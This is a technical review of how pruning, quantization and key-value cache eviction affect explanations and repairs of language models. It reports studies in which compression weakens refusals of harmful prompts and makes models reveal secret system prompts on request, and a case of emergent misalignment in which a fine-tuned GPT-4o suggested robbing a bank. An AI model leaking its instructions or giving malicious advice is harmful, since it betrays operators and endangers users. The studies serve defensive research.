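An engineer may compute an explanation on the original model, because the tools already work there, and use it to debug a compressed copy. This assumes that the explanation also applies to the copy. Tropeano and colleagues tested part of that assumption by comparing the highest-scoring tokens before and after pruning. When they removed one layer from Mistral, LIME's top tokens on a set of easy science questions stayed almost the same. The overlap shrank as they removed more layers. They found this pattern in all 16 combinations of dataset and attribution method for Llama-2 and in 10 of 16 for Mistral.

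The measured faithfulness of the explanations varied after pruning, but a person would probably not notice this by looking at the heat maps. Four annotators marked the words they considered relevant in a small sample of texts, and the attributions agreed with these marks about as well after pruning as before, so the explanations stayed plausible.

Quantization can also change what an explanation refers to. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran the same texts through an original model and copies with rounded weights, and used the same sparse autoencoder to read the internal states of both. Duan counted a learned feature as surviving if its activity in the two models correlated above 0.9. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

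| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 6 bits, most of the features that failed the test had become less exact, and none had a correlation below 0.5. Features with low peak activity were the most vulnerable. Only 5% of the quarter with the lowest peak activity survived at 6 bits, against 92% of the quarter with the highest. Magnitude pruning, set to worsen perplexity by a similar amount, damaged mostly the same features.

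The risk in a well-made product is probably lower than these figures suggest. Duan used plain rounding, while widely used methods such as GPTQ and AWQ choose the rounded values more carefully. Before compression, the Gemma model had a perplexity of 459 on Wikipedia text, or 46 with a longer context, compared with about 8 for the smaller TinyLlama in the tests by Hatefi and colleagues. Something in Duan's set-up was therefore unusual, so the small changes in perplexity are hard to interpret. Duan also did not test whether a repair or an audit based on the changed features would fail.

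*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) reports more reassuring results. Quantizing to 4 and 8 bits generally had minor effects on confidence calibration, and about the same number of neurons were almost never active. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because the number of inactive neurons can stay the same while the active ones respond to somewhat different texts.

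Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of explanation, the kind that models write themselves. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, they quantized six models of 7 to 72 billion parameters with GPTQ, AWQ and a third common method. The faithfulness of the explanations typically declined modestly, by up to 3.9%, and no method was consistently best.

When debugging, it is safest to reproduce the failure on the compressed copy and compute the explanation there. If the explanation tools only run on the original model, the engineer can use them there to find a suspect passage, then delete that passage from the compressed copy's prompt and see whether the error disappears. This takes far less computing than monitoring average faithfulness throughout pruning, which Tropeano and colleagues recommend. Their evaluation took more than 6,000 GPU hours.

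### Rare cases and refusals

A general benchmark can hide the loss of an entire ability. If 2% of requests are of a rare kind and accuracy on them falls from 90% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 points. Pruning by relevance can cause such a loss. In Mozer and Smolensky's network, the unit for the exception had the lowest relevance, so it would be removed first. Hooker and colleagues studied bias in compressed models in 2020, and researchers have since examined fairness, toxicity and invented content in summaries.

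Ordinary benchmarks contain no harmful requests, so they don't show whether a pruned model still refuses them. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) removed layers from small language models of several families. The intact models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts, and the pruned models refused 29% to 51%. The study counted refusals by matching phrases, which agreed with a person's labels on 92% of 240 responses, so counting errors are unlikely to explain the drop.

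Retraining a pruned model can restore refusals, but only if the retraining data includes them. The intact Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Retraining on a mixture with safety examples restored both kinds of refusal. When another method of choosing the data allocated no text to safety, the retrained model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. A developer who tested only harmless prompts would have seen the lower refusal rate as an improvement.

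Quantization can affect safety behaviour too. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) cites studies in which quantization weakened models' refusals, shifted their truthfulness or brought back knowledge that developers had tried to make them forget. According to the paper, the use of internal explanations to investigate such changes is still preliminary.

### What the calibration data leaves out

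Importance scores can cause these losses directly, as an example with Wanda's score (weight size times input norm) shows. Suppose a weight of 0.8 carries an input that is about 5 on harmful requests and 0.01 on everything else. A weight of 0.1 into the same neuron carries an input that is always about 0.5. Over 1,000 tokens of ordinary text, the scores are

$$0.8 \times 0.01\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.25, \qquad 0.1 \times 0.5\sqrt{1000} \approx 1.58$$

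The pruner removes the larger weight. On a harmful request, this changes the neuron's output by 4, while removing the other weight would have changed it by 0.05. If 50 of the 1,000 tokens came from harmful requests, the larger weight's score would rise to about 28 and the pruner would keep that weight. Wanda measures importance correctly in both cases, but only for the texts it receives. LRP has the same limitation, because it assigns no relevance to a weight whose input is zero on every reference text.

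An engineer can check for this by pruning the same model with different calibration data. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) runs this test with Wanda, using one dataset chosen for safety and another for general performance, and measures how often harmful instructions succeed.

The same problem affects reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. *Think Before You Prune* (2025), a study of calibration data for these models, found that calibrating on web text from C4 led to a sharp drop in performance at high sparsity. Calibrating on reasoning text the models had generated themselves improved results by 30.9% to 47.7%. Models calibrated on C4 also wrote longer answers, which offsets some of the time saved by pruning. Another 2025 paper with the same main title, on removing whole structures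 from reasoning models, also argues that importance scores should reflect what a model does while it generates its reasoning.

*Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) found that accuracy on sentiment classification and some question answering varied considerably with the calibration data, while accuracy at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing was fairly stable. Including relevant calibration texts does not guarantee that an ability survives. In *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* (2024), calibrating in the users' language mainly helped to preserve perplexity in that language, but did not reliably preserve task performance. The study advises against using English results to predict how a pruned model will perform in other languages.

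Pruning can also increase refusals if it targets the weights responsible for unsafe output. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that the refusal rate rose from 55.7% to 93.2% on one dataset. The pruned model became less likely to begin an unsafe reply and more likely to use common refusal phrases. To interpret that figure, developers also need the refusal rate on harmless prompts, since the unpruned Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts partly because it refused many other prompts too.

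## Attention weights as a guide to what a serving system keeps in memory

Pruning removes the same weights for every user, but a serving engine can also save memory separately for each text by discarding part of the key-value cache while the model runs. To choose what to discard, the engine must predict which stored tokens the model will use later, and many methods base that prediction on attention weights. Attention weights have worked better for this than for explaining a model's answers, which is a more ambitious and disputed use, but they are still not reliable.

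### Why the cache grows

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text gets longer, so the engine can store them in the cache. Every token adds one key and one value in each layer for each key-value head. As Kolawole and Smith (2026), in *EpiKV*, put it, a text of $n$ tokens therefore requires

$$2 \cdot L \cdot H \cdot d \cdot n$$

stored numbers, where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of key-value heads per layer and $d$ the length of each vector.

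Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads that use vectors of length 128. Each token therefore adds $2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 = 65{,}536$ numbers to the cache, or 131,072 bytes at 16 bits each. The cache takes about 1.1 gigabytes for a text of 8,192 tokens and 17.2 gigabytes at the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, which is slightly more than the weights take. The engine loads the weights once for all users, but every conversation needs its own cache.

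Llama 3.1 already stores relatively little per token, because its 32 query heads share keys and values in groups of four. *H2O* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an older kind of model with 30 billion parameters, which needs 180 gigabytes to store the keys and values for 128 texts of 1,024 tokens, about ten times as much per token as Llama 3.1.

### Attention as an eviction score

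Deleting entries from the cache is called eviction. Suppose a head gives the tokens about to be evicted a combined attention weight of $\epsilon$. Its output before eviction is

$$o = (1-\epsilon)\,o_{\text{kept}} + \epsilon\,o_{\text{evicted}}$$

where the two terms on the right contain the weighted average of the value vectors in each group. After eviction, the softmax rescales the remaining weights to add up to one, so the output becomes $o_{\text{kept}}$. The change is

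$$o_{\text{kept}} - o = \epsilon\,(o_{\text{kept}} - o_{\text{evicted}})$$

If $\epsilon$ is tiny, the head's output hardly changes, unless the value vectors are extremely large. *ForesightKV* (2026) concludes from a similar analysis that the best policy for a single query is to evict as little attention as possible. But eviction is permanent, and the weights that matter are those of future queries, which the model has not computed yet.

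H2O uses past attention to estimate which cached tokens will matter later. It keeps a running total of the attention each token has received and, when the cache is full, evicts the token with the lowest total, while always keeping some of the most recent ones. In OPT models, Zhang and colleagues found that over 95% of attention weights in almost every layer were below 1% of the largest weight for the same query. Accuracy fell drastically when they masked the tokens with the highest totals. With the cache limited to 20% of its full size, H2O largely preserved OPT-30B's performance on six tasks. Totals of past attention worked as well as totals that included future attention.

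Zhang and colleagues also suggest that 5% of the cache might be enough, since the rest receives so little attention at each step. But different steps may need different tokens, so a system that discards tokens permanently has to keep more. They report up to 29 times the throughput of two other serving systems, and up to three times that of FlexGen, the system on which they built H2O. The comparison with FlexGen is a better measure of what eviction contributed.

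*SnapKV* (2024) compresses the prompt once, before the model starts to answer. It uses the end of the prompt as an observation window and sums the attention that queries in this window give to each earlier token. Each head keeps its highest-scoring tokens, some of their neighbours, and the whole window. This works if the model keeps attending to the same parts of the prompt as it generates the answer. *ECOKV* (2026) questions keeping the whole window, because the last few tokens are not always the most important. In its experiments, shrinking the window, sometimes to a single token, often gave substantially better results by leaving more room for other tokens.

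### Attention sinks

A serving system can use a fixed amount of memory, however long the text becomes, by keeping only the most recent tokens and ignoring attention weights. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested this method with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. With the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, perplexity was 5,158, which means the model had stopped working as a language model. The failure began when the first tokens of the text left the cache.

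Xiao and colleagues then looked at the attention maps of Llama-2-7B. Above the bottom two layers, heads throughout the model attended heavily to the first token, whatever it was. When the researchers kept the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40. It was 5.60 when they replaced those four tokens with line breaks, so the model needed tokens in the first positions, but their content hardly mattered.

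Xiao and colleagues' explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant, so the surplus goes to the first tokens, which every later token can attend to. They call these tokens attention sinks. The equation for eviction shows why removing a sink does so much damage. If a head gives 90% of its attention to a sink whose value vector is close to zero, its output is about $0.1\,o_{\text{kept}}$. Evicting the sink raises this to $o_{\text{kept}}$, so the head adds ten times as much to the residual stream.

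The large weights did mark tokens that the computation depended on, but it took the removal test to establish this and the test with line breaks to rule out the tokens' meaning as the reason. A person looking only at a heat map of these weights would think that the first word was central to the meaning of the text.

StreamingLLM, which Xiao and colleagues built on this result, keeps the first four tokens and a moving window of recent ones. Perplexity stayed steady over 4 million tokens, but the model cannot use anything that has left the window, so steady perplexity does not mean that it can retrieve earlier text.

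*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports the explanation with a task in which a model must respond only at a trigger token. At all other tokens, a one-layer softmax model put nearly all its attention on the first position. With ReLU instead of softmax, the attention weights no longer had to add up to one, and the same model solved the task without a sink.

If the softmax causes attention sinks, designers can give heads another way to do nothing. Xiao and colleagues trained three models with 160 million parameters from scratch. The first was ordinary. The second added 1 to the softmax denominator, as Miller proposed, so that the weights could add up to less than one. The third was trained with a learned sink token at the start of every text. The table gives each model's perplexity with a cache of 1,024 tokens.

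| Model | No first tokens kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 |
| 1 added to the denominator | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The learned token alone was enough to end the model's dependence on the first tokens, whereas the model with the added constant still depended on them.

Later designs made the constant learnable. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each head has a learned number $z'$ that enters only the denominator:

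$$s_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k} + e^{z'}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the head's raw score for token $j$ and $s_j$ is the resulting attention weight. A head with a large $z'$ can bring its total attention close to zero. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes this as eliminating the attention sink, but *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still found sinks on the first token of gpt-oss 20B, especially in the middle layers. The latter paper suggests that the model also uses the first token to add a constant vector to its states, which a number in the denominator cannot do.

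*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) instead multiplies the attention output by a learned gate that can bring it close to zero. This removed sinks in models of 1 and 15 billion parameters. According to *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026), gating cut the share of attention on the first token from 47% to under 5%, and Qwen3-Next uses it. An engineer who wants to evict first tokens should test the particular model, since a feature meant to replace sinks may not have done so.

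### Retrieval heads and separate budgets

Heads differ in how far back they need to read. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) looked for heads that copy facts from a long text, using a test in which a short sentence (the needle) is hidden among irrelevant passages. As *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) sets out the method, a head retrieves a token if its largest attention weight is on that token at the moment the model writes the same token. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle that it copies in this way:

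$$\text{score}_h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $g_h$ is the set of tokens the head retrieves and $k$ is the needle. The 2024 paper found that chat and long-context versions of a model use the same retrieval heads as the original. It also attributes some compression methods' loss of facts to their effect on these heads.

The score misses heads that pass information on without copying it word for word. *DuoAttention* (2024) therefore tests what happens to the model's output when a head loses access to old tokens. It gives every head a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and computes

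$$\alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{streaming attention}$$

where streaming attention covers only the sinks and recent tokens. As *ZigzagAttention* (2025) explains, all gates start at 1, and training on long texts with hidden passkeys then adjusts them so that the model keeps its original behaviour. Heads whose gates stay high keep the full cache. The others keep only sinks and recent tokens. If half of the key-value heads in Llama 3.1 8B could do with the short cache, a text of 131,072 tokens would need little more than 8.6 gigabytes instead of 17.2. *ZigzagAttention* modifies the selection so that each layer contains only one type of head.

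This method leaves every head working, whereas the pruning experiments removed whole heads. The gates also have a firmer basis than attention weights because they are trained by comparing outputs. But that training uses a synthetic retrieval task, so a head that matters for some other use of distant text could lose its cache.

### Tokens that become important later

*H2O* and *SnapKV* both assume that a model will keep attending to the tokens it has attended to so far. *G-KV* (2025) tested this by dividing the last 512 tokens of generated texts into four windows and listing the earlier tokens that each window attended to most. The lists differed, and they differed more when the share of tokens to be kept was smaller. Attention to a token can drop and later return, so a policy that relies on one window can evict a token that the model would attend to again.

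The problem is worse when the engine compresses a prompt before the question arrives. Chat products often put the same system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation, so its cache is an obvious target for compression. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested five eviction policies on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B. Their system prompts contained an instruction not to disclose the prompt, followed by a task instruction, such as a required format. They compressed only the system prompt, then either gave the model a task or asked it to repeat its instructions.

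With most policies, the models kept following the task instruction well even at high compression, but began to reveal that instruction when asked. A developer who tested only task performance would have missed this. At very high compression, leaks decreased because the models no longer had enough of the text to repeat.

The order of the instructions explains much of the result. If a system prompt has 60 tokens of secrecy instruction followed by 140 tokens of task instruction, and the cache holds 100 tokens, StreamingLLM keeps the first four and the last 96. It therefore retains 4 of the 60 secrecy tokens and 96 of the 140 task tokens. SnapKV has a similar bias because its observation window lies in the later instruction, whose tokens are unlikely to attend much to the earlier one. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order, the task instruction suffered instead, though not to the same degree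 under every policy.

They tried two repairs without changing the amount of compression. The first, fair eviction, keeps the same share of each instruction, which is about 30 and 70 tokens in the example. The second protects the key words of the secrecy instruction. The table gives the average of the rise in task accuracy and the fall in leakage, both on a scale of 0 to 1, for compression that removed 40% to 70% of the entries.

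| Policy | Fair eviction, Llama 3 | Fair eviction, Qwen 2.5 | Protected words, Llama 3 | Protected words, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.220 | 0.183 | 0.196 | 0.169 |
| SnapKV | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.051 | 0.124 |
| H2O | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.114 |

StreamingLLM, which selects tokens by position alone, had the most to gain. On Qwen, protecting the right words helped SnapKV and H2O much more than equal shares did, so these methods were also using attention scores to keep the wrong tokens within the instruction. Chen and colleagues found that with some prompts of 3,000 to 4,000 words, the model revealed its instructions even with a full cache, so compression does not cause all the leaks.

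*AnchorKV* (2026) argues that researchers test cache compression almost entirely for accuracy rather than for its effect on safety training, a criticism that also applies to pruning. It proposes a retention rule that also takes account of a direction linked to harmful requests. The strength of this adjustment needs to be set carefully, because at an extreme setting attacks succeeded 78% of the time, more often than with ordinary compression.

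### Reading ahead and explaining an answer

Reasoning models generate thousands of tokens before they answer, so their own text fills the cache. Kolawole and Smith compared eviction policies on 495 competition problems, using two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives accuracy in percent for caches of 512 and 1,024 tokens. RaaS, an earlier method, keeps a token for as long as current queries attend to it.

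| Policy | Llama-8B, 512 | Llama-8B, 1,024 | Qwen-7B, 512 | Qwen-7B, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No eviction | 69.9 | 69.9 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| H2O | 56.6 | 66.7 | 52.5 | 65.3 |
| RaaS | 64.8 | 69.9 | 65.3 | 69.9 |
| EpiKV without recent attention | 57.8 | 63.2 | 63.0 | 70.7 |
| EpiKV | 66.5 | 70.3 | 66.1 | 75.2 |

Under most policies, the extra errors came mainly from loops. On Qwen-7B with 1,024 tokens, *H2O* led to 68 more errors than no eviction. With it, 69 more answers ran to the length limit, and one fewer finished with a wrong result. In one loop, under EpiKV without recent attention, the model found the correct answer, 2220, restated it hundreds of times and then wrote the digit 2 until it reached the limit.

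The two versions of EpiKV distinguish how much an answer depends on a token from how useful that token is to keep in the cache. To find out which parts of a reasoning text an answer depended on, Kolawole and Smith overwrote 32 tokens at a time and had the model answer again. A score based on how sharply each token changed the model's internal state predicted the effects of overwriting better than *H2O*'s accumulated attention did. But ranking tokens in the cache by this score worked less well than ranking them by the attention they received from the last eight tokens, especially on Llama-8B. The full version also fills cache space that the other leaves empty, but using the internal-state score to fill it lowered accuracy in most tests.

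Timing accounts for at least part of the difference, because EpiKV refreshes the attention ranking every 128 steps and never updates the other score. Even so, the score that better identified what the answer depended on was worse for choosing what to keep. Recent attention shows which text the model is still using, and the model needs some of that text only to stop once it has finished. An engineer could use recent attention to manage the cache without learning which reasoning step produced a wrong answer.

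Using attention this way is also difficult in practice because fast attention software never stores the full table of weights. When Kolawole and Smith made a model return the table, one pass filled an 80-gigabyte GPU at 8,192 tokens, while the fast version could handle 65,536. They report that vLLM, a popular serving engine, does not expose the weights during generation. EpiKV works around this by recomputing attention for a few queries in one layer. The survey *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026) also advises against relying on attention scores alone and recommends the size of the stored vectors as an additional signal that takes little computation.

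### DeepSeek's trained indexer

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, built the forecast into the model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its technical report, describes a small network called the lightning indexer. For a query at position $t$ and an earlier token $s$, the indexer computes

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s)$$

The sum covers the indexer's few heads, which have their own short queries $q$ and keys $k$ and a weight $w$ for each head. The main attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, or 1.6% of a text of 131,072 tokens.

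DeepSeek first froze the main model and trained only the indexer to imitate its attention. For each query, the target $p_t$ was the attention each token received, summed over all heads and rescaled to add up to one. The loss measures how far the indexer's distribution is from the target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(I_t)\big)$$

This took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens. DeepSeek then switched on the selection and trained the whole model for another 943.7 billion tokens. The main model learned from predicting text, as usual, while the indexer still learned only from attention.

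The report found no substantial loss compared with the previous model, V3.1-Terminus, on short or long texts. On one independent long-text test, the experimental version of V3.2 scored four points higher. These results are good evidence that attention can guide selection in a deployed model, but they don't prove that the original model needed only 2,048 tokens per query. The long second stage of training let the model adapt to the selection, as retraining does after pruning.

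The indexer's training loss uses the main model's attention weights but not its answers, so the indexer can learn to predict what the model will attend to without representing why attending to it leads to one answer rather than another. Its output is therefore not an explanation by the test applied earlier to pruning scores.

V3.2 also avoids the main danger of eviction, because it keeps every token's entry and chooses again for each query. A token that one query skips is still available to the next. However, this selection saves computation but not storage, and the indexer still has to score every earlier token. *IndexCache* (2026) proposes reusing one layer's selection in others. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) measured the effect of this reuse on V3.2. Keeping a quarter of the indexers caused no clear loss on three long-text benchmarks. Keeping one in 32 lowered accuracy by 29.8 points on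 LongBench v2 but by only 2.7 on the easier LongBench, so testing on LongBench alone would have missed most of the damage. Additional training of the shared indexers reduced the loss on LongBench v2 to 5.2 points.

*DeepSeek-V4* saves storage by using learned weights to merge neighbouring tokens into single cache entries. Some layers merge only a few tokens into each entry and use an indexer to select which entries to read, while others merge far more tokens per entry and read every entry. For a text of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs a cache 10% the size of V3.2's. *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU–GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) reports that a 43-layer V4 model needs a 14.6-gigabyte cache for 32 texts of 64,000 tokens each. By the earlier formula, Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, would need about 270 gigabytes for the same texts.

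*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) goes further by sharing entries between layers and storing them at 4 bits. In the second half of the model, later indexers search only the candidates that an earlier indexer selected. This reduces scoring further, but if the earlier indexer misses an entry, the later ones cannot recover it for that query.

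## Repairs made where an explanation points

To manage a cache, a serving engine only has to predict which tokens the model will read next, but an engineer repairing a fault has to find a part of the model that can be changed to remove the fault without affecting anything else. Explanations often point to a part, and changing it often works. However, if the same change would have worked just as well elsewhere in the model, the explanation contributed nothing to the repair.

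### Causal tracing and the ROME edit

The best-known repairs of this kind change single facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the internal states that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, depends on when it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

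1. The model reads the prompt normally, and the program saves every internal state.
2. The model reads the prompt again with random noise added to the vectors of the subject ("The Space Needle"), which usually makes it lose the answer.
3. The program repeats the noisy run but overwrites one state with its saved value.

The effect of that state is the probability it restores:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one state restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

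Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, feed-forward outputs mattered much more than attention outputs. Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name.

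They tested this by writing new facts into one such layer with a method called ROME. It treats the second weight matrix $W$ of a feed-forward block as a store that returns a value vector for each key vector. The key $k_*$ is the average activity of the block's hidden units at the subject's last token. An optimiser then finds a value $v_*$ that would make the model give the new answer, and ROME changes the matrix to

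$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. Any other key $k$ receives a share of the change equal to $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$ divided by $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*$. An unrelated subject may have a share near zero, while a subject whose key has a share of 0.2 gets a fifth of the change, so an edit to one physicist can spill over to another.

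Meng and colleagues made 7,500 edits, each inserting a false statement, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table shows how often the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original, and how often the original answer was still more probable for neighbouring subjects (here, other physicists).

| Method | New answer, same prompt | New answer, rephrased prompt | Neighbours still right |
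|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, small changes only | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method that made the new fact hold across other wordings without damaging many neighbouring facts. Knowledge neurons, an earlier method that picks neurons by a gradient-based attribution score, hardly changed the answers.

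ROME and fine-tuning change the weights in different ways, so the table cannot show how much the location contributed. To test this, Meng and colleagues ran ROME at every combination of layer and token position. It worked best at the subject's last token, and the new facts generalised best when the edits were made in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had found the largest effects.

The edits also had drawbacks. Volunteers found the edited model's text somewhat less fluent than text from the model with small fine-tuning changes. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is in" does not change which landmark it gives for Seattle. Meng and colleagues present ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to correct many facts.

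### Does the traced layer matter?

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether a fact that traces strongly to a particular layer is easier to edit in that layer. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, and ran ROME on each fact at nine layers. They measured success as a share of the possible improvement:

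$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}$$

The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. If tracing were a good guide, the correlation would be strongly positive. The edited layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in the score, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

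These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. The 94.7% probably reflects mainly the failures at the last layer. Even so, an engineer who can edit successfully at nearly any layer doesn't need the trace, and tracing pointed to layers 16 to 20 for many facts that ROME could edit at layer 6.

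Hase and colleagues tried to bring the two measurements closer together. They erased facts instead of replacing them, strengthened facts the model already knew, and used four editing methods, some of which changed five layers at once. In these experiments the choice of layer explained less of the variation, 58.5% on average, which left more room for tracing to add to the explanation. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. One of its clearest contributions came from training the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, a task that copies the tracing procedure but has little practical use.

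Hase and colleagues' explanation is that many layers add information about a subject to the residual stream, and a strong edit in one layer can override what the others add. Tracing finds where the model carries the information, which may not be the best place to change it, so a successful edit is not extra evidence that the trace was right. They do credit tracing with drawing attention to the subject's last token, and they limit their conclusion to short factual prompts and models no larger than GPT-J. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a language model that is not a transformer, cites their result as another reason to test the edit across layers.

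### Editing the layers that look a fact up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) confirmed the doubts about causal tracing but found a use for a more detailed explanation. They argue that methods measuring only the effect on the output tend to pick the parts of the model that retrieve a fact and format it as an answer. Changing those parts can leave the fact in the model, and a different question may still bring it out.

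They therefore looked for the layers that retrieve the fact. For 1,567 athletes, they trained probes to read each athlete's sport from the model's internal states, and chose the feed-forward layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. For other facts, they patched single paths between components to find which feed-forward layers pass information to the components that write out the answer. They then fine-tuned only the chosen layers to make the model give a new answer, and added terms to the training loss to protect other facts and general text.

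Guo and colleagues compared editing the lookup layers with fine-tuning either the whole model or the same number of weights chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching or at random. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they tested each fact with the original prompt and in a multiple-choice format. They also retrained the edited models on the old answers for half of the facts and checked whether the old answers for the other half came back. Edits based on tracing or attribution patching often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model, and sometimes did worse. Edits to the lookup layers held up best against new formats and retraining, and had fewer side effects.

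Probes were useful here because the edits then tested whether the model used the information the probes had detected. The extra robustness matters most to a developer removing private or dangerous knowledge that someone may try to recover. It matters less for correcting an outdated date, and finding the lookup layers took manual analysis.

### Removing weights tied to toxic or repetitive text

A fault in behaviour is harder to locate than a fact because it has no single subject token to trace. *RESCUE* (2026) adds that the faster circuit-finding methods look for the parts of a model that preserve a behaviour, but repairing an error requires finding the parts that caused it. It proposes using feedback from several answers to the same prompt to learn which parts those are.

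Hatefi and colleagues tried to meet the same need in a small OPT model by comparing LRP relevance on general text and on unwanted outputs, as described earlier. For toxicity, they collected 93 prompts whose replies scored at least 0.9 on Perspective, a service that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. For repetition, they used 53 prompts that reliably made the model repeat itself.

They then removed 100 neurons for toxicity, about 0.3% of the neurons in the first half of the feed-forward blocks. For repetition, they removed about 7,000 individual weights, or 0.03%. They report that average toxicity fell significantly and that replies became less repetitive, but they show the size of both changes only in graphs. The effect varied by prompt. In the best case, perplexity on Wikipedia text did not get worse. Choosing what to remove by Wanda or by gradients gave only partial improvements.

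The prompt-by-prompt results come from the same prompts that Hatefi and colleagues used to choose the neurons, so they don't show how the model would respond to new prompts. Those prompts were also selected for extreme scores. If the model samples its words at random, a second set of replies would probably score lower on average even without pruning, although this would not explain why LRP did better than the other ways of scoring neurons. Perplexity on Wikipedia is also a weak check on side effects, as it is for any pruned model. Hatefi and colleagues recommend pruning as a lighter alternative to fine-tuning, but fine-tuning a 125-million-parameter model takes little computing.

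### OpenAI's features for misaligned replies

Researchers at OpenAI have applied learned features to emergent misalignment in much larger models. This is a fault in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it give malicious replies to unrelated questions. For example, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

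Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, ran both versions of the model on 44 test prompts, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features, then narrowed the list to the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly while leaving no more than 10% of replies incoherent.

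The strongest feature responded to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, its activity rose noticeably even though the ordinary evaluation still showed no misalignment.

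This is good evidence that the feature can control the fault, but it is less impressive as a repair, since a product could hardly accept incoherence in up to one reply in ten. Ordinary fine-tuning repaired the model with very little data. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which left 0.1% of replies misaligned. Training on correct health advice for as many steps left 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code, so it had kept more of the original fault. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour did not quite return to normal levels even after longer training.

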